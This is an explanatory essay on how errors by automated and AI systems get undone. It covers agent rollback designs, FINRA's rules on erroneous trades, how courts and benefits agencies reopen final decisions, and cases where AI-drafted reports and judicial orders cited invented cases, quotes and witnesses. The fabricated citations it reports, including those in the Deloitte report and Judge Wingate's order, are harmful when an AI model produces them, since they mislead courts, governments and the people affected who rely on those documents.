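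Deloitte Australia had to correct a report it had written for the Australian government on the system that penalises jobseekers. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. Deloitte reissued it in October 2025 without the false references and with a disclosure that it had used generative AI. It also agreed to refund part of its fee. The original report also included an invented quotation from a court judgment, and the same kind of error has since appeared in court rulings.

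The correction was fairly easy because there was one report, one customer and one official web page. Even so, the original had been public for about three months, and replacing the file did not correct the copies people had already downloaded. The government department said the recommendations had not changed. That may be right, but a reader who had trusted the report because of its references would need to check the recommendations again. The refund compensated the department for the poor work, but not anyone else who had used the report.

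### Undoing automated actions

An AI agent is a system that can use tools to act, for example by running code, changing a database or sending a message. Anthropic studied 998,481 actions that its customers' software had requested from its models and found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. This estimate is uncertain because Claude classified the actions, privacy limits prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data, and some of the actions may have been simulations. Almost half of all the actions studied were in software engineering, where old versions of files are usually easy to restore, so the irreversible share may rise as agents take on other work.

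Patil and colleagues proposed an early way to reverse agents' mistakes. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. A user could therefore let the agent act, look at the result and undo it if necessary. Their software, GoEx, offers two ways to do this.

The first is to carry out an opposite action. If an agent adds a row to a database, GoEx can delete the row. GoEx looks up the opposite action in a table and, if it finds none, prompts a language model to suggest one. It then records whether the suggestion worked, so that the model should be wrong "at most once". But even one failure could do harm. In an example from Patil and colleagues, a command to delete a Slack message could remove the wrong number of messages if the model fills in the details incorrectly. Developers who need a guarantee can write the table themselves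 and limit the agent to the actions in it.

The second way is to keep the earlier state. For a database, GoEx can leave a change provisional until the user confirms it. For files, it can use Git, a program that stores successive versions. This is more reliable, but it takes up storage, and other users of the database may have to wait.

Neither method can retrieve an email that someone has read. For actions that cannot be undone, GoEx limits the possible damage by restricting what the agent can access. An agent asked to send a Slack message gets access to Slack but not to the user's bank. A spending limit also restricts the damage, since an agent that can pay out at most £5,000 a day cannot lose more than £15,000 if its operator takes three days to notice a fault. Patil and colleagues described a design but left many questions open, and they did not report how often GoEx's undo actions succeeded.

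Later systems use more ideas from databases, especially the saga, introduced in 1987. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga divides a long task into small steps and pairs each with a compensating transaction, which offsets that step if a later one fails. Compensation may not restore the original position. For example, a traveller who cancels a hotel booking may get the room charge back but still owe a fee.

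An operator that suspects its model of making mistakes should not depend on the same model to choose the compensating actions. *RAC* criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to find the right action and its inputs, because the model may invent them. GoEx has the same weakness when its table is empty.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats actions differently depending on whether they can be reversed. For example, if an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails the traveller, Atomix lets it make the bookings at once but holds the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email. If everything succeeds, it sends the email and treats the bookings as final.

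To test this, Mohammadi and colleagues had a model carry out 30 simulated retail tasks while 30% of its actions failed at random. With Atomix, it completed 57% of the tasks without leaving stray or duplicate effects. With most alternatives, it completed between 0% and 7%, but a simpler method that returns to a saved point and repeats the work reached 53%. With only 30 tasks, the difference between 57% and 53% is too small to be meaningful. Atomix did better in a separate test with emails, where it held back all 500 that it should have stopped and sent all 500 valid ones.

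The email result depends on someone having labelled emails as irreversible beforehand. Atomix also does not check whether an action makes sense, so if an agent writes to the wrong customer and every step succeeds, the email goes out. Once a task is final, Atomix no longer provides a way to reverse it, so it protects against failures during a task but not against a defect that somebody discovers a month later. To reverse the task at that point, the operator would have to keep the list of compensating actions and check that each still works, because the hotel may no longer accept cancellations or the customer may have spent the refund.

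Other systems try to catch the problem earlier or recover from it automatically. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called STRATUS records an agent's actions and reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse. *POLAR* criticizes this approach because people can examine the recovery plan only after the agent has acted. Its own method checks the planned sequence of actions in advance but does not simulate their full result, so some harmful plans could pass.

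*Always-On Agents*, a survey of research on lasting agents, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, about 6%. It also notes that recovery can be dangerous because a system may repeat its earlier actions after a restart. For example, a payments agent restored from a backup could pay the same people twice.

### Cancelling clearly erroneous trades

Stock markets have dealt with automated mistakes for years and allow very little time to undo them. FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, has a rule called *Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* for trades in listed shares that take place away from an exchange. FINRA can void such a trade if its price is too far from a reference price, usually the price of the last sale before it.

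| Reference price or event | Outside normal hours | In normal hours, for shares without price bands |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 20% | 10% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 10% | 5% |
| Over $50 | 6% | 3% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a stock last sold for $40 a share and a program sells shares at $35 in the evening. That price is 12.5% below the last sale, past the 10% threshold, so FINRA can cancel the trade. At $37 the difference is 7.5%, and the sale will normally stand even if the program had a fault. For trades in a single stock outside normal hours, the FINRA officer can also consider other factors, such as a system malfunction or recent news.

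During normal trading hours, from 9:30 am to 4 pm, most shares have price bands meant to prevent trades too far from recent prices. FINRA therefore reviews trades made in those shares during those hours only in limited cases, for example if the bands were unavailable or a broker's technical fault let a trade through outside them. A broker that asks for a review because of such a fault must certify that the fault was genuine. FINRA made these limits on reviews permanent in a rule change it filed with the SEC, the US securities regulator, in 2022.

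A FINRA officer generally has to act within 30 minutes of learning about the trade, or by the start of trading the next day in extraordinary circumstances. If the same badly mistaken information about a share distorts trading over several days, the officer has until the start of trading on the day after the last trade to cancel the whole series, except for any trade that has already reached its settlement date. The parties can usually appeal, but not if FINRA made the decision together with other market supervisors.

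Exchanges have similar rules for their own trades, and TXSE (2026), an exchange in Texas, uses almost the same wording in places. Exchanges have traditionally given traders 30 minutes after a trade to ask for a review. According to the SEC, the New York Stock Exchange and its sister exchange NYSE Arca filed rule changes in September 2026, so their deadline may have changed.

The limits are short because other people act on a trade immediately. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at the mistaken price of $35 and sells them a minute later at $40. If FINRA then cancels only the purchase, she owes 1,000 shares she no longer has and must buy them at the current price. The longer the delay, the more trades depend on the first one. FINRA acknowledges in its rule that when an event involves many shares, trades may need to become final immediately to keep the market orderly.

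A fixed threshold also leaves some real errors in place. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* reports that the exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, but only where the price was at least 60% away from the reference price. An investor who sold at 59% below the reference price therefore bore the loss.

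Operators of AI systems could copy parts of this for actions where a number makes errors obvious. A company whose agent buys supplies could agree with its suppliers that either side may cancel an order within an hour if the price differs by more than 20% from the last one. Short limits work for traders because they see the price at once and monitoring trades is their job. But a claimant may need months to discover that a program misread her income, and a 30-minute limit would end her right to a correction before the decision letter arrived.

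## When courts reopen decided cases

Courts allow far more time than stock markets for correcting mistakes, but nearly every judgment becomes final in the end.

### How a judgment becomes final

*Res judicata*, Latin for "a matter decided", stops people from bringing the same dispute to court twice. In American law it has two parts. Claim preclusion bars the parties to a final judgment on the merits from suing each other again over the same claim, even with arguments they could have raised the first time but did not. Issue preclusion bars a party from disputing a question again in a different lawsuit if the parties actually contested it, the court decided it and the judgment depended on it.

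These rules protect wrong judgments as well as right ones. Plaintiffs in seven lawsuits accused department stores of fixing the price of women's clothing, and a court dismissed all seven. The plaintiffs in five suits appealed and got the dismissals reversed, while those in the other two filed new suits instead. In *Federated Department Stores v. Moitie* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the original dismissal still bound the plaintiffs who had not appealed, whether or not it was correct. If a faulty AI system had supplied the evidence in several lawsuits, parties who did not appeal could likewise remain bound by the judgments, even if others won their appeals.

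A court also loses the power to change a decision once it has finished with the case and is *functus officio*, meaning that it has done its job. In England this normally happens when the court seals the written order. In *In re L and B* (2013), the UK Supreme Court upheld a judge's decision to change her finding before the order was sealed. She had first found that a father injured his child, then decided two months later that she could not tell which parent had done it. Until American federal judges enter the final judgment, they can revise any ruling that does not end the whole case. After the final judgment, the parties have 28 days to ask for changes to it.

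The loser of a US federal civil case normally has 30 days to appeal, or 60 if the federal government is a party. In England the limit is usually 21 days, and a court can extend it. American courts are stricter. A federal judge told a prisoner, Keith Bowles, that he had 17 days to appeal when the rules allowed only 14, and Bowles filed on the sixteenth day. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that he was too late.

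### Whether a second look brings the truth nearer

Finality saves money and lets people get on with their lives, but the best-known defence of it is about truth. The law professor Paul Bator's *Finality in Criminal Law and Federal Habeas Corpus for State Prisoners* (1963) considered habeas corpus, the procedure prisoners use to ask a court to rule their detention unlawful. Prisoners convicted in state courts were using it to reargue their cases before federal judges.

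Bator pointed out that no procedure can guarantee a correct verdict. If the chance of a mistake justified a second decision, it would also justify a third and a fourth. A later court therefore needs a reason to think its answer will be better, and it often has to work with older evidence and weaker memories. Bator wanted federal judges to ask whether the state courts had given the prisoner a full and fair chance to argue the point. If they had, the federal judge should not decide it again. He also worried that trial judges would take less care if someone else always made the final decision.

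Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, shared Bator's concern about endless challenges but proposed a different way to limit them. In *Is Innocence Irrelevant?* (1970), he argued that a prisoner who complains of a constitutional violation should usually also have to make a plausible case that he is innocent. The prisoner would have to show a fair probability that a jury would have had a reasonable doubt if it had considered all the evidence, including anything discovered since the trial and anything the police had obtained illegally. Friendly made exceptions, such as when the defendant had no lawyer at trial.

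A prisoner may find evidence that casts doubt on her guilt after state courts have fairly considered and rejected her constitutional complaint. Bator's test would normally keep her case closed, but Friendly's would reopen it.

DNA testing later weakened part of Bator's argument, because a test done twenty years after a trial can be much more reliable than anything the jury heard. It also raised a problem for Friendly, because a standard based on innocence will miss many innocent people if judges cannot recognise them. Brandon Garrett's *Judging Innocence* (2008) studied the first 200 Americans cleared by DNA tests after conviction. Before the DNA results, courts had reversed the convictions of only about 14% of those whose appeals produced written decisions, and some judges had called the evidence of guilt overwhelming.

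The Supreme Court has adopted some of Friendly's approach. Under *Schlup v. Delo* (1995), a prisoner can get past certain procedural barriers by showing that probably no reasonable juror who saw the new evidence would have convicted him. But in *Herrera v. Collins* (1993) the Court declined to hold that innocence alone entitles a prisoner to federal relief.

### From slips to closed appeals

Clerical mistakes are the easiest to correct. If a judge awards $85,000 but the written judgment has $8,500, a US federal court can correct the figure at any time under Rule 60(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, although it needs the appeal court's permission while an appeal is pending. England has a similar "slip rule", and neither rule lets a judge reconsider how much to award.

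Reopening what the court actually decided is harder. Rule 60(b) gives six grounds for relief from a final civil judgment:

| Ground under Rule 60(b) | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 1. Mistake, inadvertence, surprise or excusable neglect | A reasonable time, and at most one year |
| 2. New evidence that the party could not, with reasonable diligence, have discovered in time to ask for a new trial | A reasonable time, and at most one year |
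| 3. Fraud, misrepresentation or misconduct by the other side | A reasonable time, and at most one year |
| 4. The judgment is void | A reasonable time |
| 5. Someone has satisfied the judgment, it rests on an earlier judgment that a court has since reversed, or applying it in future is no longer fair | A reasonable time |
| 6. Any other reason that justifies relief | A reasonable time |

Under Rule 60(b) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party who wants to reopen a case because of mistake, newly discovered evidence or fraud by the opposing party must ask within one year of the judgment, however late the problem comes to light. A party can also ask the court to set aside a void judgment, but courts treat a judgment as void only for basic defects, such as a lack of jurisdiction or a failure to notify the defendant of the case. The rule's last ground, "any other reason that justifies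 relief", requires extraordinary circumstances, and a party who has missed the one-year limit cannot use it to revive a claim of mistake, new evidence or fraud.

Until *Taylor v Lawrence* (2002), England had no established way to reopen an appeal that the Court of Appeal had decided. The case began as a boundary dispute between neighbours. After their appeal, the losing side discovered that the trial judge had used the winners' solicitors for his own will during the case. The Court of Appeal held that it could reopen a decided appeal in exceptional circumstances, but refused to reopen this one.

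The power is now in rule 52.30 of the Civil Procedure Rules. A court can use it only if reopening is necessary to avoid real injustice, the circumstances are exceptional and make reopening appropriate, and no other effective remedy exists. The applicant needs the court's permission and has no right to an oral hearing or to appeal against a refusal. The courts look for something that undermined the integrity of the earlier proceedings, such as bias or fraud, so a strong argument that the first decision was wrong will not normally be enough.

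### Criminal convictions and changed science

Courts give finality less weight when a person's liberty is at stake. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) investigates possible wrongful convictions and can send them back to an appeal court. To do so, it must find a real possibility that the court would not uphold the conviction, normally because of evidence or an argument that nobody raised before. The court then decides whether the conviction is unsafe.

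The commission has to predict how the judges will rule, which may make it too cautious. It twice turned down Andrew Malkinson, who spent 17 years in prison for a rape he did not commit, before referring his case in 2023. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* reports that calls for more testing in England and Wales grew after judges overturned his conviction because of DNA evidence. All 50 US states have laws on DNA testing after conviction, but Delaware sets strict deadlines and Florida excludes people who pleaded guilty.

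In 2013 Texas passed a broader law, Article 11.073 of its Code of Criminal Procedure, which covers scientific evidence that was unavailable at the trial or that contradicts what the prosecution relied on. The prisoner must show that the new evidence would be admissible and that, if the jury had heard it, he probably would not have been convicted. A court must consider whether the science, the method or the expert's understanding has changed. Because medical opinion on shaken baby syndrome had changed, the state's highest criminal court used the law in 2024 to order a new trial for Andrew Roark, who was convicted in 2000 of injuring a baby.

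### The FBI's review of hair comparisons

The largest American test of how courts treat a discredited method involved FBI hair comparison. For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hairs under a microscope and testified about whether they matched. Nobody knew how common a given combination of hair features was, so nobody could tell how much a match proved. DNA tests eventually cleared three men whom the examiners had helped to convict, and the government agreed to review old cases.

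The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers took part in the review. Its *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) reports that the government had identified nearly 3,000 cases and examined about 500 by March 2015. In 268 of these, an examiner had testified against a defendant at trial, and the testimony contained errors in 257 (96%). Of the 35 defendants in this group who were sentenced to death, 33 had faced flawed testimony and nine had already been executed.

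Wisconsin Watch (2017) describes three kinds of error. Examiners claimed that a hair came from one particular person, put a probability on the match, or cited their past casework as if it showed how rare such a match was. The 96% therefore measures how often examiners overstated their evidence, not the share of defendants who were innocent or the share of matches that were wrong.

Even after an error was found in a transcript, the defendant had to ask a court to overturn the conviction, relying on *Napue v. Illinois* (1959), which forbids prosecutors to use evidence they know or should know is false. In federal cases, the Justice Department agreed not to argue that defendants had filed too late. It could not make that promise for the states, where most of the testimony had been given. Some transcripts and laboratory reports also still had to be found.

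A defendant could lose even when the government admitted that the testimony was false and that it should have known so, if the court found that the testimony had not mattered. In *United States of America v. Dennis T. Butler*, Srinivasan (2020) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that false evidence is material if there is a reasonable likelihood that it could have affected the jury's verdict. The defendant does not have to show that the jury would probably have acquitted him.

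Butler was convicted of murder in 1971, largely on the testimony of two heroin users who contradicted themselves at the trial. An FBI examiner supported them by testifying that in about 10,000 comparisons, he had been unable to tell two people's hair apart only four or five times. The appeals court reversed the trial court's refusal to set aside the conviction, with one judge dissenting. A year earlier, it had done the same for a man named Ausby, after a trial judge considered the other evidence against him "overwhelming" (D.C. Circuit, 2019).

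The test is whether the evidence influenced the jury, so a defendant can win even if the method happened to give the right answer. Jesse Redmond was convicted of sexually assaulting a neighbour after an examiner testified that a hair from her bed was consistent with his. A later DNA test could not exclude him as its source. But the jury had deadlocked at one point and acquitted him on two of three charges. In *Jesse R. Redmond, Jr. v. United States*, Judge Beckwith (2025) held that the government had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the testimony made no difference. Redmond got a new trial because the government could not prove this.

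Courts can also order new trials on some convictions in a case and leave others standing. According to NACDL (2016), a Massachusetts judge ordered new trials in January 2016 on George Perrot's rape conviction and two of his burglary convictions because of the hair testimony, but left a third burglary conviction standing. Deciding cases one at a time is slow, and courts and legislatures have sometimes cancelled many convictions at once, as with thousands of Massachusetts drug cases and Britain's Post Office Horizon convictions.

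### A judgment based on a faulty AI tool

Suppose a federal court orders a builder to pay $80,000 because an AI tool identified his voice in a recording of a promise he denies making. Nine months later, the tool's developer recalls that version because it confuses people with similar accents.

The builder's best ground is new evidence under Rule 60(b)(2), and he has three months left to use it. He must show that he could not have discovered the defect earlier with reasonable diligence, and that the new evidence would probably have changed the result. If the other side knew about the defect and hid it, he could also rely on misconduct. The judgment is not void, because the court had jurisdiction and heard both sides.

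If the recall comes after 15 months, both of these grounds have expired. The builder could argue that the case is extraordinary, but a judge would probably treat this as an attempt to offer new evidence too late. He would have a better chance if the judgment had continuing effects, such as an order never to contact the other party, because a court can stop applying an order that is no longer fair. In England he could ask to appeal late with fresh evidence. He would need to explain the delay and show that he could not reasonably have obtained the evidence for the trial, that it was credible and that it would probably have had an important influence on the result.

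A general error rate will rarely prove that a particular judgment was wrong. If 4% of the tool's matches were false, each match was still 96% likely to be right. Rerunning the recording through a repaired version would provide much stronger evidence, particularly if that version found no match and independent tests had shown that it was accurate. That would also meet Bator's objection, since the court would have a reason to trust the second answer more than the first. The builder could do this only if somebody had kept the recording, and he would need the original output and the version identifier to show that the recall covered his case.

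The best ground for reopening a criminal case depends on what the prosecutor knew. Federal officials had long known the limits of hair comparison, so *Napue* applied. It would not apply if prosecutors had used a voice tool in good faith before anyone could have found the fault. A prisoner in Texas could then rely on Article 11.073, and one in England could apply to the CCRC.

The choice of ground can decide the case. Suppose there was a 30% chance that the jury would have acquitted without the voice match. That could well be enough under *Napue*, which requires only that the false evidence could reasonably have affected the verdict. It would not be enough in Texas, where the prisoner must show that he probably would not have been convicted.

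### Invented cases in judges' rulings

AI errors can also get into a court's own rulings, because a judge or their assistant used a chatbot or because the judge signed an order that a lawyer had drafted. These errors are easier to prove than a fault in a voice tool, since anyone can look up a case and find that it doesn't exist. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a crowd-sourced database of about 1,600 court documents, from 35 countries, that contain AI hallucinations (material the AI made up or got wrong).

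Two American federal judges withdrew such rulings in July 2025. On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey issued an opinion that let a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix go ahead. The company's lawyers wrote to him about errors in the opinion on 22 July, and he withdrew it soon afterwards. Neals (2025) explained that a student intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that his staff had released an early draft by mistake. A footnote in the replacement opinion states that the court withdrew the draft.

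In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary order on 20 July blocking a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. The order named plaintiffs who were not in the case, quoted phrases that are not in the law and cited statements from four people who may not exist. The state pointed out the errors two days later, and Wingate replaced the order the next day. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help with a draft that nobody had properly reviewed.

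Both judges could act quickly because neither ruling had ended its case. They still had the power to revise their rulings, so nobody had to satisfy Rule 60(b) or wait for an appeals court.

Wingate's replacement order did not remove all the errors. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that it still cited a decision that does not exist, although a local news site had questioned the citation that same month. Wingate also refused to restore the original order to the public record and called its mistakes "clerical". He later explained that he meant a failure to check information, not errors in his main reasoning. But a clerical mistake under Rule 60(a) is one made in recording a decision, so invented witnesses do not qualify. The clerk's office kept a copy of the original, and the state had attached another to a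 motion, which the appeals judges were glad to have.

In August 2025 Wingate extended the block on parts of the law with a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the court decides the case. According to Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), the injunction incorporated the replacement order by reference, including its citation of the non-existent case. Removing the injunction took an appeal and about 14 months. Brewer reports in *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* (2026) that one appeals judge asked whether the court could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. Judges in the hair cases had asked a similar question about the juries.

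On 22 October 2026 the appeals court cancelled the injunction and ordered a different judge to take over. In a passage quoted in National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), it criticised Wingate for removing the invented facts without explaining why his order should still stand. The court also found serious errors of law, so the decision does not show that one fictitious citation would be enough to overturn an injunction. It did not decide whether the Mississippi law was constitutional. The law could not take effect immediately because the plaintiffs had several weeks to ask for a rehearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

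The people in two Georgia cases were in a weaker position, because their trials were over. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, described in Watkins (2025), a woman had asked a court to set aside her final divorce decree, arguing that her husband should not have been allowed to notify her of the case by publishing a notice. The trial judge refused in an order that relied on two fictitious cases and had apparently been drafted by the husband's lawyer, according to Reason (2025). On 30 June 2025, the state's Court of Appeals cancelled that order, penalised the lawyer and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. The divorce remained in force, but she could again argue that it should be set aside.

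A trial court refused Hannah Payne, who had been convicted of murder, a new trial after using a prosecutor's brief that cited non-existent cases. In May 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court set aside the refusal, sent the case back and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026). The ruling did not overturn Payne's conviction, but the trial court has to reconsider her request without the false citations. It may still refuse her on valid grounds.

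More such orders have come to light since. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) describes a June 2026 case in which a Georgia court had signed an order drafted by the plaintiffs' lawyer. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), an Oklahoma judge told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that his order cited two nonexistent cases.

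A party who notices an invented citation too late may lose the chance to challenge it. Berman also mentions a litigant who forfeited the complaint that a court had relied on fictional cases. In a federal civil case, someone who finds an invented citation after the time for an appeal could ask the judge to correct it as a mistake under Rule 60(b)(1). The Supreme Court confirmed in *Kemp v. United States* (2022) that this rule covers judges' own errors of law. Some courts expect such a request before the appeal deadline, and none can accept it after a year. The judgment would then probably stand unless a lawyer had deliberately deceived the court, a ground that has no fixed time limit.

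## When agencies reopen administrative decisions

Agencies often have wider powers than courts to change their own final decisions, and many can do so without waiting for an appeal. A benefits office that finds a fault in its program may be able to correct its decision on a claim years after the claimant lost her right to challenge it.

Time limits and a person's reliance on the original decision restrict an agency's power to reopen it, usually more when a revision would hurt the person than when it would help. Someone who has spent an overpayment in good faith may be unable to return it, while an agency that underpaid someone only has to pay what it already owed.

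### Five sets of rules

In the United States, a Social Security decision becomes final if the claimant does not request a review in time. The agency may still reopen it, on its own initiative or at the claimant's request, under 20 CFR 404.987 (reproduced by the J. J. Keller Compliance Network). The Social Security Administration's *§ 404.988. Conditions for reopening* allows this for any reason within 12 months of the first decision notice, and for "good cause" within four years. Good cause includes new and material evidence or a clerical error in computing the benefit (eCFR, *§ 404.989 Good cause for reopening*).

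After four years, the agency needs a special ground, such as fraud, to reopen a decision. One of these grounds protects claimants by letting the agency correct a clerical error, or an error that is plain from the evidence it had at the time, in an unfavorable decision of any age.

Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a separate benefit for people with very little money, has stricter rules. The Social Security Administration's *§ 416.1488. Conditions for reopening* allows reopening for good cause only within two years, and after that only for fraud, so the poorest claimants have the least time. They also have little recourse if the agency refuses, because the Supreme Court held in *Califano v. Sanders* (1977) that courts generally cannot review a refusal to reopen unless it raises a constitutional question.

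German law treats social benefits differently from most other administrative decisions. A teaching text from the legal publisher Mohr Siebeck (2026) explains that even an unlawful decision becomes final unless it is void. The Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG) then makes exceptions:

- Section 48 lets an agency withdraw an unlawful decision.
- Section 49 lets it revoke a lawful one in certain circumstances.
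- Section 50 removes some of the recipient's protection while somebody else, such as a neighbour, is challenging the decision.
- Section 51 entitles a person to a reopening if the facts or the law have changed in her favour or she has new evidence. She must normally ask within three months of learning of this.

Under section 48, withdrawal is mostly at the agency's discretion. The main restriction, also found in Bavaria's parallel law, is that an agency may not withdraw a money benefit if the recipient relied on it and that reliance deserves protection (Gesetze Bayern, *Art. 48 Rücknahme eines rechtswidrigen Verwaltungsakts*).

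For social benefits, section 44 of the tenth book of the Social Code (SGB X) replaces this discretion with a duty. If an agency got the law or the facts wrong and paid someone too little as a result, it must withdraw the decision, even after the time for an appeal has passed. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit (federal employment agency) explains the duty to its staff in *§ 44 SGB X Rücknahme eines rechtswidrigen nicht begünstigenden Verwaltungsakts* (2018). Back payments can reach up to four years before 1 January of the year in which the claimant asks or, if she does not ask, the year in which the agency acts. A claimant who asked on 30 December 2018 could therefore receive arrears from 1 January 2014, while asking three days later would move that date to 1 January 2015.

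In the United Kingdom, the Social Security Act 1998 distinguishes revision from supersession. A revision under section 9 normally changes a decision from the date it first took effect, while a supersession under section 10 replaces it from a later date, such as when the claimant's circumstances changed. A claimant normally has one month to ask for a revision for any reason, and officials can extend this to about 13 months. After that, she usually needs to show an "official error", meaning a mistake by an official that nobody outside the department caused or materially contributed to. A request on this ground has no time limit.

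The definition of official error refers to mistakes by officers, but section 2 of the same Act lets a computer make decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. A tribunal would probably treat a computer's mistake as an official error, because otherwise claimants would lose this protection whenever the department automated a decision.

France has a much shorter general limit. Under its code on relations between the public and the administration, an agency may withdraw a decision that gave someone rights only if the decision was unlawful, and only within four months of making it. If the decision was obtained by fraud, the agency can withdraw it at any time. The person can also ask at any time for the decision to be replaced with a more favorable one, provided that this does not harm anyone else's rights. Specific laws can override the code, and benefits often have their own time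 limits.

Australia's best-known case on reopening administrative decisions concerned a student named Bhardwaj, whose visa the government had cancelled. The evening before a tribunal was due to hear his challenge, his adviser faxed the tribunal to say that Bhardwaj was ill. The message did not reach the tribunal member, who upheld the cancellation in Bhardwaj's absence. When the tribunal learned of the mistake, it held a hearing and restored the visa. The immigration minister argued that the tribunal had no power to decide the case twice.

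In *Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs v Bhardwaj* (2002), the High Court of Australia disagreed, with one judge dissenting. The law required the tribunal to offer Bhardwaj a hearing. Because he had not had one, the first decision had no legal effect and the tribunal still had to decide the case. The judgment applies only to jurisdictional errors, in which a decision-maker goes outside its legal powers or fails to do something on which those powers depend.

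Australia's social security agency rarely needs this argument to reopen a case, because a statute lets it review its decisions at any time. The argument can still matter for back payments, because if a claimant asks for a review more than 13 weeks after receiving the decision, any increase normally starts only from the date she asked.

### An underpayment found three years later

Suppose a program misreads a woman's work record and awards her a disability benefit of 900 a month, in local currency, instead of 1,000. The decision takes effect on 1 March 2023 and nobody appeals. On 1 March 2026 an engineer finds the fault, and the woman asks for a correction the same day. By then she has lost 100 a month for 36 months, or 3,600 in all.

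| System | May or must the agency reopen? | How far back does it pay? | Who must act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security | May, for good cause | To the start: 3,600 | The agency or the claimant, within four years |
| Germany, SGB X | Must | Up to four years, counted from 1 January: 3,600 | The agency once it recognises the error in her case, or the claimant by asking |
| United Kingdom | May, for official error | To the start: 3,600 | The agency or the claimant, with no time limit |
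| France | May, if the new decision is better for her | Depends on the limit for the benefit; two years would give 2,400 | The claimant |
| Australia | May; must decide again if the first decision had no legal effect | Normally from the date she asks, so nothing for the past; possibly 3,600 if the decision had no effect | The agency or the claimant |

The Australian result depends on how a court would classify the mistake. Misreading a work record is probably an ordinary error of fact, so the decision would stand until the agency changed it. She could then ask for compensation under a discretionary scheme for defective administration. If the program had never considered something the law required it to consider, such as her medical condition, she would have a stronger argument that no valid decision had been made.

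The result can also depend on the type of benefit. An American SSI decision of the same age would normally stay closed, because the two-year limit for reopening has passed. German basic income support usually allows only one year of arrears instead of four, so she would get money from 1 January 2025, 14 months' worth, or 1,400.

If the engineer found the fault after five years instead of three, the total underpayment would be 6,000. A German agency would still have to correct the decision, but it would pay only from 1 January 2024, so she would lose 1,000. The American agency could still reopen the decision to correct a clerical or plain error. It would be too late to reopen it for an error that only new evidence revealed, and the Social Security Administration (2017) instructs its administrative law judges to refuse late requests unless one of the special grounds applies.

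Germany's duty is the strongest of the five, but it has a gap that matters for automated decisions. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's instructions require staff to act when they recognise an error in a particular case, for example while working on the file or after an audit, but do not require regular checks of old decisions. An agency that knows its program was faulty but has not traced the affected claims could therefore say that it has not recognised an error in anybody's case.

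The claimant can close this gap by asking for a review, but her request must make clear what she wants reviewed. If it contains nothing to suggest that the decision was wrong, the agency may refuse without re-examining the case. A claimant who does not know about the fault is unlikely to supply that evidence. A public notice giving the dates, the type of claim and the nature of the error would help her far more than the right to ask alone.

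Agencies may also ignore small errors. The Social Security Administration's *When and Why SSA Reopens* (1989) tells staff to apply a "tolerance rule" before they reopen a benefit computation. This is sensible when correcting a single case would cost more than it is worth. But an automated error of $1 a month for 100,000 people comes to $1.2 million a year, and software could correct every case at little cost per person.

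### The same mistake as an overpayment

Now suppose the program awarded her 1,100 a month instead of 1,000. By March 2026 she has received 3,600 too much. She gave the agency correct information, did not notice the mistake and spent the money on rent and food.

In Germany, a person who was awarded too much can normally keep the money if they have spent it, because their reliance on the decision deserves protection, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *§ 45 SGB X Rücknahme eines rechtswidrigen begünstigenden Verwaltungsaktes* (2018). They lose that protection if they deceived the agency, gave it wrong information intentionally or through gross negligence, or knew or obviously should have known that the decision was wrong.

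An agency also has only two years to withdraw a continuing award if the recipient acted in good faith. Those two years have passed, so the German agency cannot even reduce her future payments to 1,000. But it can withhold later increases until the correct amount catches up with what she receives.

Recipients who acted in bad faith get less protection, but agencies still face a deadline. To recover past payments, an agency must act within one year of learning the facts that justify recovery. In an example from the instructions, a man admits obtaining unemployment benefit by deception, and the agency learns of this on 20 June 2017. Nobody reacts until 21 May 2018, when an employee gives him until 25 June to comment. By then the year has run out, so he keeps the money. An agency that receives thousands of automated fraud alerts could miss many of these deadlines if it has too few staff to read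 the alerts.

The American agency could reopen her case for good cause, since four years have not passed. It could then ask for the 3,600 back. She could request a waiver if she was not at fault and repayment would leave her unable to meet ordinary living expenses or would otherwise be unfair. After four years, the agency could not use the special ground for plain errors to reduce her benefit, because that ground applies only in the claimant's favour.

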